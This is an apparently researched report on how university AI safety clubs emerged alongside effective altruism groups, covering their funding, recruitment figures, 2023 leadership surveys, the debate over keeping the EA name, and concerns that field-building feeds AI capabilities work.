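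Open Philanthropy was supporting the Initiative by February 2023, shortly after it lifted its pause on new longtermist grants. It paid $151,678 for the Harvard club's office and $143,751 for office rent at MIT, then $612,470 for MIT AI Alignment's running costs and office. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* records another $550,000 for the Harvard club in November 2023. The largest grant, $1,170,000 for the running costs of both clubs, followed in October 2024, according to Good Ventures. These five grants total about $2.6 million. Open Philanthropy gave the Initiative about $672,000 more for bootcamps, student research, outreach and education, some of which also helped the clubs.

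### From reading to research

A student who has read about alignment for ten weeks can explain the problem but may not know how to help solve it. Stanford's organisers had noticed this before the split among EA members, many of whom had become convinced that AI was the most pressing problem but did not feel they had the skills or opportunities to work on it.

Mukobi proposed using the reading group to test interest. Those who finished it and still seemed promising would become core members, with regular one-to-one meetings, advice on which university classes to take, and a weekly coworking session where everyone told the group what they planned to finish. He estimated that one organiser could support 16 readers and five core members in ten hours a week. By June 2023 the club had moved away from significant parts of this plan, as Mukobi acknowledged in an added note, though he considered the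 club's first year quite successful.

The Harvard and MIT clubs went straight to research projects, pairing 20 undergraduates and graduate students with mentors in AI safety and governance. The programme started only in late October. One organiser guessed that six to ten projects were under way at the end of term, each with one to three students, and that almost none of the students had done research before. The organiser thought they were mostly learning skills, and had told some of them in advance that their projects were unlikely to be useful for alignment. The Crimson reported that by March 2023 members' projects had included new ways to detect anomalous behaviour by AI systems and an attempt to find the parts of a system responsible for a particular behaviour.

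The clubs also held two weekend retreats that autumn, with 85 attendees in all, and invited guests from Redwood Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. Several students said afterwards that they were much more likely to pursue careers in AI safety. People often feel that way after a weekend with people who impress them, and the enthusiasm can fade, but a student who meets a researcher may also find a mentor or an internship, which is a more lasting benefit.

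Other clubs struggled most to find mentors. At Georgia Tech, no professors were actively interested in AI safety for some years, and remote research programmes filled up quickly. For a long time only the most involved members, most of them organisers, did research. In April 2025 the club tried using university staff as mentors and experienced student organisers as research managers. More than 30 students answered its call for researchers, and six projects were running that summer.

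### Five times as many applications at MIT

Jeyapragasan's *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (June 2023) compared recruitment through AI safety programmes with recruitment through EA community building ("CB"). At MIT, he wrote, AI safety programmes had received about five times as many applications as EA programmes over the previous year, with similar levels of outreach. The gap was wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. About two dozen students with strong results in international competitions or significant research experience took part in the AI programmes, while very few such students took part in the EA ones. He reported a slightly smaller gap at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, and much stronger interest from graduate students and professors in AI safety groups than in groups about EA or existential risk.

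Jeyapragasan had experience running both an EA group and AI safety groups, but he had just spent a year building the AI safety clubs. He gave the ratio without the number of applications behind it, and "similar levels of outreach" was his own estimate. Two programmes can send the same number of emails and still differ greatly in free food, paid staff and the personal recommendations that the AI clubs used heavily.

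The timing also helped the AI clubs. ChatGPT appeared in the middle of that academic year, and by spring newspapers were covering AI heavily. Meanwhile, the FTX collapse had hurt EA's reputation, although Jeyapragasan thought it had affected top students' view of EA less than he first expected. ChatGPT and the FTX collapse can't explain the whole gap, because the 230 applications to the Harvard and MIT fellowship came in before either event. Some of the demand came from students who simply wanted to study AI. A Harvard and MIT organiser acknowledged that many of the people the research programme attracted were excited about AI and did not care much about safety.

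Applications also overstate the number of people who stay. The combined retention rate for the two universities' AI programmes was 46%. If MIT's AI programme had kept that share of its students and the EA programme had kept everyone, a ratio of five to one among those who started would have fallen to a little over two to one. MIT's actual rate was lower than 46%, so the ratio could have fallen further, but EA programmes lose people too. The AI programme's advantage in numbers was probably real, but "five times" doesn't measure how many more people ended up working on AI safety.

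The careers of those who stayed matter more than either number. One reader replied to Jeyapragasan that EA members often give the community years of their time, and that AI safety clubs had yet to show they could inspire the same commitment. Others knew people who had completed AI safety programmes and then taken or applied for jobs making AI more capable, because safety jobs were scarce. Jeyapragasan accepted that the clubs were too young for early interest to prove much, and that many of the people he expected to matter most had come to AI through EA. However, an organiser at Carnegie Mellon had much the same experience as he did of attracting technically skilled students. Many students there were interested in AI safety, and few people came to both AI safety and EA events.

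### The clubs since 2023

All four clubs continued after their founders stopped running them, though the amount of evidence about what they achieved varies. MIT AI Alignment now claims more than 300 active members, over 1,300 people in its online community, and 43 papers by members and alumni. Membership is open to people from across the Boston area, and members get free computing power and a 24-hour office. Applicants must first complete the club's introductory course, which requires no background in AI, or have equivalent experience.

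The Harvard club renamed itself the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). Its technical fellowship requires basic knowledge of machine learning, and the readings leave out governance. The two clubs still hold joint retreats every semester. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative has added its own research fellowship, and some members of its first summer cohort have since joined Redwood Research and the interpretability company Goodfire, according to the initiative's *Research Manager, AI Safety*.

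According to his profile at his research group, OATML, Davies later joined the founding team of the UK AI Safety Institute, set up its group that tests the safeguards of advanced AI systems, and started a PhD at Oxford in 2024. By 2024 Mukobi was a research fellow at the RAND Corporation and about to start a PhD at Berkeley. Both were committed enough as undergraduates to start a club, so their careers are a poor guide to what happened to ordinary members who came to have dinner and read a paper.

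Gaurav Sett founded Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative in 2022, the same year the EA group ran its first course. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv reported that the club received over 160 applications in 2024–25 and ran 16 discussion groups of six to eight students. They estimated that fewer than 20% of participants became engaged members, or about 25 people at most. More than 90% of the club's organisers and engaged members had come through the same programme. Most participants left after the short course, but it was an effective way to find a small number of committed people.

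In April 2026 Georgia Tech reported that more than 70 students take part in its AI safety club each semester and that members had published 13 papers at leading conferences in two years. It listed Anthropic, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute among alumni's employers but didn't say how many alumni had worked at each. It also featured a first-year student who got into research through the club and worked on predicting protein structure. The project may have been excellent training, but a count of members who do research would include him even if he never works on safety.

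Because they expected short AI timelines, the Georgia Tech organisers decided in 2025 to put more effort into graduate students, who could redirect their research at once, and less into advertising to undergraduates, who would need at least two years to become useful to an employer. An organiser at the University of Chicago disagreed. His club gives beginners a first research project, which he thought could bring a job in AI safety about a year closer, though the whole path would still take three years or more. He expected slower progress in AI than most organisers did, and admitted that this made his club's approach easier to defend. Chin and Rodskog (2026) are more optimistic, saying in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* that the most talented students often go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to twelve months.

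There are certainly more clubs than in 2022, though no recent count covers the whole world. In autumn 2025 the fellowship run by Kairos, a non-profit that supports AI safety groups, included student organisers from 51 universities in 11 countries. In July 2026 Chin and Rodskog found groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities, and launched a project to find students who might start more.

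Yixiong and Parv list New York University and the University of Southern California among strong universities without a group. New York University's EA group was among the 16 in the 2022 tally, and a student helped start USC AI Safety that autumn. If the list is right, both campuses have since lost their groups. Student clubs are prone to closing because their leaders graduate every few years. Yixiong and Parv urge organisers to write down, before they leave, how to do every recurring job and whom to contact for help.

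## The argument over keeping AI safety inside effective altruism

By mid-2023 the clubs at Harvard, MIT and Stanford had shown that students would get involved in AI safety without going through EA first. People who ran or funded EA groups then had to decide how far to follow the clubs' example. They disagreed about where new organisers and grants should go, and later about whether AI safety organisations that came out of EA should acknowledge their origins. Hardly anyone wanted to close EA groups or stop EA donors from funding AI safety.

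### The case for separation

In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, Jeyapragasan explicitly assumed that reducing existential risk from AI is probably the most effective way to do good. Anyone who accepts this can judge a student group by how many capable people it brings to the problem, and at MIT the AI safety programmes had drawn far more applicants than the EA ones.

He also argued that many of these people do not need EA's ethics to have a reason to work on AI safety. EA asks its members to care about strangers, including people not yet born, as well as those close to them. A student who thinks AI could kill everyone within her lifetime has reason to try to prevent it even if she cares only about her friends and family. Jeyapragasan's impression was that impartial concern for the future was not the main motive for a large share, and perhaps most, of the people working full-time on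 existential risk from AI. If he was right, a group that opens with a discussion of how to compare charities puts off people who would have worked on AI safety.

He saw that this could fail because one researcher changes the odds of a catastrophe only very slightly. That small change can justify a career for someone who counts every life it might save, but a person who mainly wants to protect her own family could probably do more for them in other ways. People who joined for personal reasons might realize this and leave.

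The EA name had also become a liability after FTX, although Jeyapragasan cited a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in which only 20% of people who had heard of EA had heard of FTX. The word "altruism" also makes a club look extravagant when it pays its organisers, rents an office and hires large venues for workshops. People are less surprised when a technical club spends money this way, and if they do object, EA takes less of the blame.

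Jeyapragasan did not think members would miss out on EA's most useful ideas. Someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI still has to choose between technical research, policy and recruiting others, and choosing well requires comparing them much as EA members compare causes. He admitted that the clubs he knew had put less emphasis on careful reasoning than he would have liked, and that introducing it felt slightly unnatural.

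Others wanted AI safety to separate from EA for EA's sake. Barnes (2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, suggested that AI safety should grow among machine learning researchers, while EA grew in other causes and as a movement about its general ideas. Global health and animal welfare existed before EA and would continue without it. AI safety had largely developed inside EA, and Barnes hoped it could become as independent as those causes. He called his view rough speculation. One reader compared EA to a university, which still has a purpose after its students graduate.

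Another reader worried that people who work on global health would leave if EA did not make room for them. By his rough estimate, EA spent $400 million on global health and development in 2021, while the world spent nearly $70 billion on development assistance for health alone. People who work on global health can therefore find colleagues and money almost anywhere else, and some had told him at EA conferences that they were no longer sure EA was for them. One member who works on global health said he was happy to attend a conference if about a tenth of the attendees shared his interest, but would hesitate if only a twentieth did.

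Another argument drew on EA's own preference for problems that few people are working on. One of Barnes's readers thought "high hundreds" had been a fair estimate of how many people worked in AI safety six months earlier, but that governments and think tanks were now hiring so quickly that the field would not stay neglected. On that view, EA could leave AI safety to others for the same reason it leaves them most medical research.

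However, the separation could reduce funding for AI safety. One reader of the Open Philanthropy working group's report pointed out that much of the field's money came from donors who gave because of EA's principles. Such donors may be harder to replace if the field recruits people with no interest in those principles. Some members also wanted more contact between the causes. One, who was writing about what AGI would mean for animals, thought AI safety researchers paid too little attention to animals.

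### The case for keeping EA groups

In 2023, two people whose job was to support EA group organisers argued the other side. Both welcomed the AI safety clubs but thought some organisers should stay with EA groups.

Supporters of keeping AI safety inside EA first cited the track record of EA groups. These groups had existed for years, and 42% of respondents to a 2020 survey on EA and longtermism had mentioned local groups. Nearly everyone at a summit for university organisers had been influenced by one, though this is to be expected among EA organisers. The AI safety clubs had existed for only a year, at top universities, with unusually committed founders and plenty of money. The best-known clubs have lasted, though some others appear to have closed.

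Their second argument was that people in EA could be wrong. The risks from AI might not take the form they expect, or a more important problem might turn up. People who had learned to compare problems could then change direction, while people who had joined an AI club out of fascination with AI might not want to. EA groups also attract people whom an AI club would miss, such as a student who has no interest in computers but badly wants to know how to do the most good.

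Both expected EA groups to teach better habits of thought than AI safety groups. An introductory EA course spends weeks on how to weigh evidence and compare options, while an AI safety course can easily cover only AI. One also feared that a careless AI safety group would do more damage than a careless EA group, by exciting students about building AGI or giving professors a poor impression of the field.

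One defender of EA groups wanted people with EA's values to be in positions of influence when advanced AI arrives, because they have thought unusually hard about which catastrophes humanity could recover from. But he did not want EA members to form an overwhelming majority of those working on the problem, because people in one community tend to trust each other too readily and ignore outside ideas, as some thought had happened with FTX. He therefore also had reason to want AI safety to recruit outside EA.

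A more practical risk was that AI safety clubs would crowd out EA groups. Universities once had student groups for 80,000 Hours and for Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a share of their income to effective charities, but EA groups replaced almost all of them. A good organiser can seldom run two groups well, so an AI safety club that attracts five times as many applicants could easily take the people an EA group needs to survive. The AI club might also suffer later, since Davies had found his first Harvard members through earlier existential risk outreach.

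Neither writer thought every organiser should make the same choice. Someone who loves discussing ethics but has little interest in machine learning would probably run an excellent EA group and a mediocre AI club, and the EA group might even produce more AI safety researchers than the club would. One of the writers imagined the top five to 15 universities for AI having both kinds of group, with the AI club training people for research and the EA group helping a smaller number think about which problems matter most.

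### What people told the surveys in 2023

Open Philanthropy's working group met twice in spring 2023. Alexander Berger, then one of its leaders, invited Claire Zabel and James Snowden from his own organisation, Max Dalton and Nicole Ross from CEA, Niel Bowerman from 80,000 Hours and the philosopher William MacAskill. Stern, also of Open Philanthropy, ran the process.

Their anonymous survey asked how EA should divide its outreach, on a scale from zero (all EA-framed) through five (the current mix) to ten (all cause-specific). Most answers fell between six and eight, favouring a partial shift toward cause-specific outreach, though one person chose three. All but one respondent also disagreed that the main funders should stop paying EA group organisers, and the other was neutral.

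They rated the damage FTX did to EA's brand at an average of 4.5 out of ten, where five meant moderate damage, and nobody rated it above six. All eight opposed dropping the term "effective altruism", but seven wanted to avoid big media campaigns about EA for the time being. The group seems to have wanted to keep using the name among people who already knew it and to use it less with everyone else.

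A larger survey followed that summer. CEA staff organised the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people in influential positions in EA, and sent its invitees a questionnaire beforehand. Of the 45 people asked, 41 replied, mostly in early August. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so 4 was neutral.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI safety work should include many more people who are not into EA | 5.7 |
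| Most EA outreach should discuss AI safety as a cause | 5.6 |
| Most AI safety outreach should avoid presenting EA ideas or assuming EA frameworks | 5.4 |
| The top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety student groups | 5.4 |
| EA should focus more on building particular fields than on building EA | 4.7 |
| EA should try to make some of its principles a core part of the AI safety field | 4.6 |

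In the second and third ratings, invitees wanted AI safety groups to recruit without mentioning EA, but wanted EA groups to keep talking about AI safety. This one-sided separation would help AI safety reach new people but do much less to create the room for other causes that Barnes and several of his readers had hoped for.

The two surveys should not count as independent evidence. All eight members of the working group were on the invitation list for the Meta Coordination Forum, as were Jeyapragasan and BlueDot's co-founder Dewi Erwan. The larger survey mainly shows that the working group's opinions were common among the people its members worked with.

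The forum's organisers, Justen, Base and Li of CEA, also sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research, and 19 replied. A majority agreed that most EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should drop the EA brand. Most also wanted separate EA and AI safety student groups at the top 20 universities, but they were unsure about the top 100, where a campus may not have enough organisers for both.

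Only 35% of the experts replied, and Justen and colleagues warned that experienced CEA employees already knew the people on the list. The answers were therefore probably more favorable to EA than those of the whole field would have been, which makes the majority for dropping the brand more striking.

When asked whether engaging with EA makes equally talented people better or worse at AI safety work, 14 experts gave an average of 4.9, apparently on the same seven-point scale. Several credited EA with teaching people to take risks seriously and set sensible priorities. Others said it had steered promising researchers towards abstract or unproductive work, or linked them to something outsiders found cultish. The same bias makes this result harder to trust, because people who believed EA had made the field worse would have been less likely to know CEA's staff or to spend time on their questionnaire.

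### Who did not get a say

Readers of the working group's report soon noticed that the group had no representative of animal welfare and nobody from an organisation such as Charity Entrepreneurship, which starts charities that mostly work on global health and animals. One reader objected that many of the group's members were current or former trustees or senior executives of Effective Ventures, which Britain's charity regulator was then investigating. Another asked why a funder, rather than CEA or a wider meeting, should lead a discussion about the movement's future.

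Stern had already answered some of this criticism by stressing that the group had no power to make decisions. But Open Philanthropy and CEA could each act on much of what they had discussed, and an organiser whose salary depended on either had good reason to care about even a non-binding opinion.

An organiser at EA NYC, the New York City group, complained that nobody in the room spent their days introducing people to both EA and particular causes, as her team did with hundreds of people. She feared that funders would let long-standing regional groups decline and then pay for new, AI-specific groups in the same cities, although the old ones already had staff, contacts and experience of running events. Another reader thought the point was to create new organisations, because a group that kept EA's staff and customs would probably keep attracting the same people under a different name.

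The Meta Coordination Forum's list was somewhat broader. It included Lewis Bollard, who leads Open Philanthropy's grants for farm animal welfare, and several people who worked on promoting donations. CEA also let anyone in EA fill in a similar survey, but announced it only in an EA Forum post, and just 36 people responded. In his summary, Michel Justen wrote that he wished he had publicised it more.

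The 36 volunteers also tended to favour a distinction between EA and AI safety. On whether to focus more on building particular fields than on building EA, they averaged 4.1, against 4.7 among the invited leaders. This modest gap suggests that the leaders were more enthusiastic about the change than the volunteers, but that the two groups were not at odds. The volunteers also raised concerns that the leaders' averages could not capture. One asked how a focus on AI safety would affect EA in poorer countries, and another wanted CEA to check whether university groups pressed their members to favour one cause. The sample was too small and self-selected to show how common these views were.

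### Whether AI safety should admit its roots

By 2025 much of the separation had happened. BlueDot and the leading student clubs recruited under their own names, and 80,000 Hours had made AI its main focus. Some people in EA were now more worried about what the new organisations had stopped discussing than about where to recruit.

One long-standing member illustrated the problem with an account of a retreat, which he admitted he had fictionalised. In his account, a local EA group had taken a neutral name but kept the same causes. Only three or four of the about 25 people at the retreat were vegetarian or vegan, where he would once have expected around 70%. When somebody gave a short talk on earning money to donate, the audience asked whether charities really work. Almost everything else was about AI.

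He accepted that organisations sometimes need a neutral name to work with people who would never join EA. But he feared that the means would gradually replace the end. An organisation might play down extinction to win respectable allies, intending to use its influence later to reduce that risk. By then it would have hired people who joined for the respectable version of its mission, and its founders might have grown used to that version too. He pointed to a BlueDot course's summary reading, which covered discrimination, copyright and privacy before catastrophic risks, and said he had met several graduates who seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk.

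These were anecdotes, and BlueDot has since rebuilt its courses. But the mechanism he described is plausible, and a reader suggested several ways it could work. An organisation might keep its aim but always find another reason to wait, or it might lose the aim a little with each compromise. Its staff might also start to chase status in new circles where nobody admired them for reducing the risk of extinction.

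He also thought disowning EA was futile, because journalists and critics can easily trace an AI safety organisation to its founders and funders. If its staff speak of EA with contempt, they help anyone who wants to dismiss their ideas about AI along with it. An invitee to the 2023 forum had argued from integrity, saying that EA should own its history, including FTX, and that people should not move to AI safety to escape it.

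The web programme director at 80,000 Hours went further in a personal memo in September 2025, arguing that AI safety still needed EA's ideas. She reasoned that because nobody yet knows what will make the arrival of advanced AI go well, people who work on it must be able to change plans without waiting for instructions. Advanced AI will also raise unfamiliar moral questions, such as whether AI systems deserve rights, and money and power give people in the field strong reasons to answer them badly. EA trains people to reconsider their plans and to reason openly about morality. She found no alternative, including the existing AI safety community, that combined these qualities as well. She thought a new movement might do better but would take too long to build.

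Her conclusion depends on how well EA members resist money and power. One critic replied that EA's work on AI had turned into a talent programme for Anthropic, and that young members were afraid to oppose the AI companies. Someone who had worked in the field answered that EA members made up less than a quarter of the trust and safety teams he knew of at leading AI companies, but over 80% of the people on the least glamorous projects he had worked on.

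A supporter of the memo said that nearly all the people he considered the best contributors to making AI go well held values close to EA's. Another reader pointed out that this was circular, because if people in EA decide which work counts as the best and encourage each other to do it, most of the people doing it will be in EA. The people building the most capable models influence the outcome at least as much, and few of them share EA's values.

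A month later, MacAskill (2025) proposed a different division of labour in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He wanted EA to take on the whole transition to a society with AGI, including questions that AI safety traditionally leaves out. He listed the welfare of AI systems, the character that developers give them, their power to persuade people and distort public debate, the danger that a few humans will use them to seize control, and the governance of space. Some people instead regarded EA as a legacy movement that would fade as AI safety grew, and others wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare.

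In 2023 a respondent to the community survey suggested that EA could be a "community of last resort" for neglected parts of AI safety. MacAskill later developed a similar idea into a programme for the movement. Few people work on most of his questions, which answers the complaint that AI safety is no longer neglected. The programme also gives EA groups work that AI safety clubs do not do, and MacAskill wanted local groups and online forums to take up the wider agenda.

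It offers less to members who hoped that separation would return EA's focus to their own causes. Someone who works on malaria would find that technical AI safety had become a separate movement, but that AI welfare and space governance had taken its place within EA. MacAskill would reply that a movement committed to following the evidence should take up the causes the evidence supports. That fairly describes EA's principles, but it assumes his judgement about the evidence, which many people in global health do not share.

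### Facts, and what EA is for

Several of these disagreements are factual, and evidence could settle them. Organisers could advertise the same course with and without the EA name and compare who applies. They could follow up the students who joined AI safety clubs in 2022, most of whom have now left university, to see whether those without altruistic motives were more likely to go into other work. That would test the main doubt Jeyapragasan raised about his own argument. They could also check whether EA groups shrank at universities after an AI safety club opened.

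The claim that EA makes people better at AI safety work is also empirical, but it is much harder to test because researchers disagree about which work is good. A study would need judges with no ties to EA to assess people's work without knowing how those people entered the field.

Facts will not settle what EA is for, because the two sides could agree on every recruitment figure and still disagree about whether a group had succeeded. Suppose Nadia, the student who came to EA in 2022, spends a year comparing problems and decides to work on animal welfare. Jeyapragasan's argument assumes that AI matters most, so by that argument her group spent a year on her that it could have spent on a future AI researcher. CEA's defenders of EA groups would consider the year a success because she thought carefully and made up her own mind.

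The 2023 invitees also disagreed about this. On average, they wanted 47% of EA's resources to go to reducing existential risk from AI, 14% to people alive in the near term and 12% to animals, but individual answers varied widely. Their mean estimate of the chance that some neglected cause deserved over a fifth of EA's resources was 26%, and the median was 10%. Someone with a high estimate has a strong reason to keep funding groups that search for new causes, while someone who puts the chance at 2% would see those groups mainly as an indirect way to recruit people into AI safety.

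The disagreement over the name is partly about facts and partly about values. People disagree about whether the EA label puts off policymakers, and about whether an organisation that EA founded and funded should mention the connection even if it does. The second question depends on how much one values openness when it has drawbacks, so a survey showing that the label is unpopular would not change the mind of someone who thinks honesty requires mentioning it.

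### Does recruiting for AI safety supply the AI companies?

Most people on both sides assumed that more recruits to AI safety would be good, but Oliver Habryka came to doubt it. He leads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and in August 2021 opened a shared office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk and in EA. Some 500 to 600 people used the office, which cost around $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors. Lightcone closed it in March 2023. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) contains the messages in which the two explained why.

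Habryka had written down many of his reasons in October 2022, before FTX failed. He thought that when people learn about the dangers of AGI, they often become excited about building it. He also thought that people worried about those dangers had been responsible for a very substantial fraction of progress towards AGI, and that the ideas and members of EA and related communities had played a large part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

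Habryka also suspected that safety research could make AI easier to sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers worked on it partly to align AI with human wishes, but Habryka guessed that it had also removed an obstacle to making AI commercially useful, and so attracted much investment. If he was right, a programme that trained more alignment researchers could speed up AI development and leave less time to make AI safe. He concluded that much field-building and EA community building, including his own, might be harmful overall.

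He acknowledged weaknesses in his case. He was very uncertain how much the community had influenced the companies, and he suspected that some of his gloom came from watching a social circle he liked become more professional and status-conscious.

In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, readers argued about how much AI had been accelerated. One estimated around five years. Habryka gave only about a 3% chance that it was more than ten, since computing power would have become cheap enough for somebody else to try the same thing. Another reader could not see how a shared office where people disapproved of speeding up AI had helped anyone do so. He was told that the office had done a lot to get people into the organisations Habryka distrusted.

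Lightcone later opened Lighthaven, a venue that hosts a changing series of events. Its staff said they regretted investing in the community that the old office served, but still believed in bringing people together in person.

MATS answered the wider objection in May 2023. It believed most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway, since most had studied machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics at graduate level and only 10% were undergraduates. It advertised mainly through AI safety and EA networks, which tended to reach people who already cared about the risks. It also paid much less than an industry internship and required applicants to know the material in AI Safety Fundamentals, which should put off people who only wanted a start in machine learning.

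MATS also judged that one additional AI safety scholar does enough good to offset the harm from five to ten additional capabilities researchers, who work on making AI more powerful. Its reasons were that safety had very few researchers, so each newcomer could find important work, and that the typical capabilities researcher did something harmless, such as image generation. By this estimate, a programme does more harm than good only if more than 83% to 91% of the people it adds to AI go into capabilities. MATS thought it very unlikely that even one to five people per cohort would do so.

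In his post on field-building, Jeyapragasan had used a similar threshold, of perhaps more than ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. One reader asked what ratio the clubs were producing. Someone guessed one capabilities researcher for every 20 safety researchers, with a range from one for every ten to one for every 50, but did not really trust the numbers. Another reader would have been surprised if the ratio were as good as one for every ten. A third gave a figure of 20 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, but this was his estimate of the ratio at which the clubs would still do good.

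These guesses differ enormously but mostly lead to the same conclusion. With an estimated ratio of one to 20 and a threshold of ten to one, the estimate could be too low by a factor of 100 and the clubs would still be worthwhile. Better data has since weakened the case for the most optimistic estimates, but the ratios remain far below the threshold. In MATS's 2024 survey, about 56 respondents worked in alignment and one in capabilities. In a 2026 online discussion, someone at MATS said its career records showed eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities. Response bias in the survey may explain part of the difference.

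A more serious flaw is that the exchange rate applies to the median researcher. Habryka's main examples were the founding of three companies and a technique that made chatbots easier to sell. A handful of exceptional people can cause effects of that size, and training programmes try hard to find such people. If one alumnus in 1,000 starts a leading AI company, a survey of alumni will probably miss him, though his effect could outweigh that of everyone surveyed.

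Defenders of field-building reply that anyone who blames the movement for OpenAI should also credit it for the field that studies catastrophic risks from AI. Without that field, they argue, the world might have built the same systems a few years later with less idea of what could go wrong. They add that AI now attracts so much money and talent for other reasons that a few more recruits will hardly affect how fast it develops. That seems convincing about recruiting today, but less so about the 2010s, when far fewer people were trying to build AGI.

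Habryka's objection also complicates the case for separation. MATS relied on EA and AI safety networks to find people who were worried about the risks, and treated its demanding application as a filter. Clubs that recruit anyone excited by AI lose part of that filter. When recruiters ask less about students' values, the work those students end up doing depends more on which jobs are open when they graduate. During an early hiring round, Apollo Research, which MATS alumni helped found, estimated that far more applicants met a reasonable standard than it could employ. Many of those applicants could have joined a large technology company instead.

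One answer is to create more places for such people to work. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS complains that an influential 2022 memo warned against "mass movement building" because it would dilute the field's quality. He adds that the leading AI companies then doubled or tripled in size each year without any such worry. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) still wants more recruitment. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) argues that many people about to join established safety teams would do more good by starting organisations that bring in others.

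Her list of those teams includes Anthropic's. MATS and Coefficient Giving count a safety researcher there as a success. Habryka worried that Anthropic had added another competitor to an arms race, and that its plan required outsiders to trust its leaders' character. Someone who shares those worries could take the same alumni records and move many of the people counted under safety to the other column. Readers cannot work out the ratio under their own definition until programmes publish how many alumni work at each AI company and what they work on.

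## The Centre for Effective Altruism and its support for student and city groups

CEA trained hundreds of student group organisers and paid some of them, so it could influence whether groups kept the EA name in ways other than argument. By the time its staff joined the debate over the name in 2023, it had already stopped giving special support to leading universities such as Stanford.

### Why CEA gave up its focus universities

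Until 2022, CEA gave extra help to selected leading universities, which it called focus universities. In autumn 2021 it launched the Campus Specialist programme there for people willing to organise full-time. Group leaders had told CEA they would consider such work if they had a manager and more career stability, so it offered funding and weekly calls with its staff. In the second half of 2021 the team assessed more than 50 funding applications and hosted 125 people at its retreats. It believed at least ten part-time organisers at top universities would not have started without its help.

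CEA nevertheless announced in 2022 that it was ending this support. Its groups team had been trying to serve the focus universities, new student groups, and city and national chapters all at once. Requests from the focus universities for basic help had more than tripled in a year, which left the team little time to try anything new. The weekly calls were also less useful than the team had hoped.

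In a survey that January, organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated CEA's support 4.2 out of 7 on average, and rated support from others, such as Lightcone and Stanford's own organisers, 5.1. At less established focus universities, the averages were 4.8 and 5.4. The comparison was a little unfair to CEA. The first survey asked about 13 kinds of CEA support but only eight kinds from others, so minor services may have lowered CEA's average. Some of CEA's retreats were also meant for less involved organisers.

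CEA also struggled to find the right team for the job. Some of its staff were more interested in projects that it thought belonged elsewhere, including direct field-building for AI safety. This was a minor reason for the decision, and CEA gave more weight to the survey and to how overstretched its staff were. Still, some people at CEA already wanted to recruit for AI safety directly, months before ChatGPT came out or FTX failed.

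CEA sent organisers who wanted funding to two new Open Philanthropy fellowships. One paid organisers at any university, whether their group was about EA, longtermism or another relevant topic. The other, the Century Fellowship, gave at least $100,000 a year for two years to promising people early in their careers who wanted to improve the long-term future. *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding* announced that the EA Infrastructure Fund would also stop most of its funding for university groups and direct organisers to the first fellowship. A student organiser at a top university could now get paid without asking CEA or running an EA group.

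CEA thought this might be healthy. It worried that it had discouraged others from experimenting by seeming to own the whole field of student groups, and believed this had already happened at the focus universities.

### How the accelerator works

CEA kept its University Group Accelerator Program for new student groups. The program had supported 32 groups in the six months before the 2022 announcement, and users rated it 9.1 out of 10.

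In 2022, the accelerator paid and mentored students who started an EA group at a university without one. In late 2023, CEA merged it into the Organiser Support Programme, which also takes experienced groups. New organisers now meet a mentor regularly during the three weeks before term, attend workshops and plan the semester with a template. Many organisers keep their mentor for the whole semester. CEA pays for the group's snacks, banners and books, but new organisers can no longer count on being paid for their own time.

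CEA has also tried to help groups survive a change of leaders. It hired a contractor to study why handovers go wrong, and he produced a template for a meeting between old and new organisers and another for training the new ones.

### The complaint that groups steered students towards AI

CEA's stipends had attracted criticism before the merger. Dave Banerjee resigned as president of Columbia University's EA group, left the movement, and published his reasons in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* in August 2023. He thought paying student organisers might be harmful and retreats could be manipulative.

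Banerjee also wrote that every highly engaged member of EA he knew had settled on AI safety as the most pressing problem, whether or not they had a background in AI. The main exceptions were already committed to animal welfare when they joined, or had a strong background in biology and went into biosecurity. He doubted that most of the students who chose AI safety had compared the causes rigorously, and had similar doubts about some of the exceptions.

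Agreement alone would not prove that groups steered anyone, because the arguments for working on AI may simply be good, or students who find them convincing may stay longer than those who don't. The exceptions are stronger evidence, because if the only people who reached a different answer already had one when they joined, the rest may well have taken theirs from the people around them. However, Banerjee knew Columbia best, and his impressions of other groups came from talking to organisers at selective American universities. One person who replied to him described a group much like his, where the president and nearly all the regular members were focused on AI safety and most conversations eventually turned to it.

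The head of CEA's university groups team also replied, though not on behalf of CEA as a whole. She said that CEA now gave stipends only to organisers who asked for them, and held back part of the money until the end of the semester so it could check that they had met its requirements. She agreed that organisers should not expect pay by default. But she had worked part-time jobs in college, and a stipend had let her spend that time on her group.

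A few months later, CEA suspended guaranteed stipends for organisers of new EA groups, explaining that the money could do more good elsewhere. This dealt with one of Banerjee's complaints but did not change which causes students heard most about after joining.

### A project designed to leave CEA

In 2023 CEA also began to help AI safety clubs. For two semesters it tried pairing their organisers with experienced mentors through the Organiser Support Programme. It then created a post to lead this work, on the understanding that the work would soon move out of CEA.

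In *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, Covarrubias (2023) set out his plans for the post. Dozens of AI safety groups were active by then, but no single organisation coordinated the programmes that brought newcomers into the field. He planned to build up support for the groups inside CEA and turn it into an independent organisation within about six months. He would spend his first month visiting the clubs at Harvard, Stanford and MIT to learn from them and win their backing.

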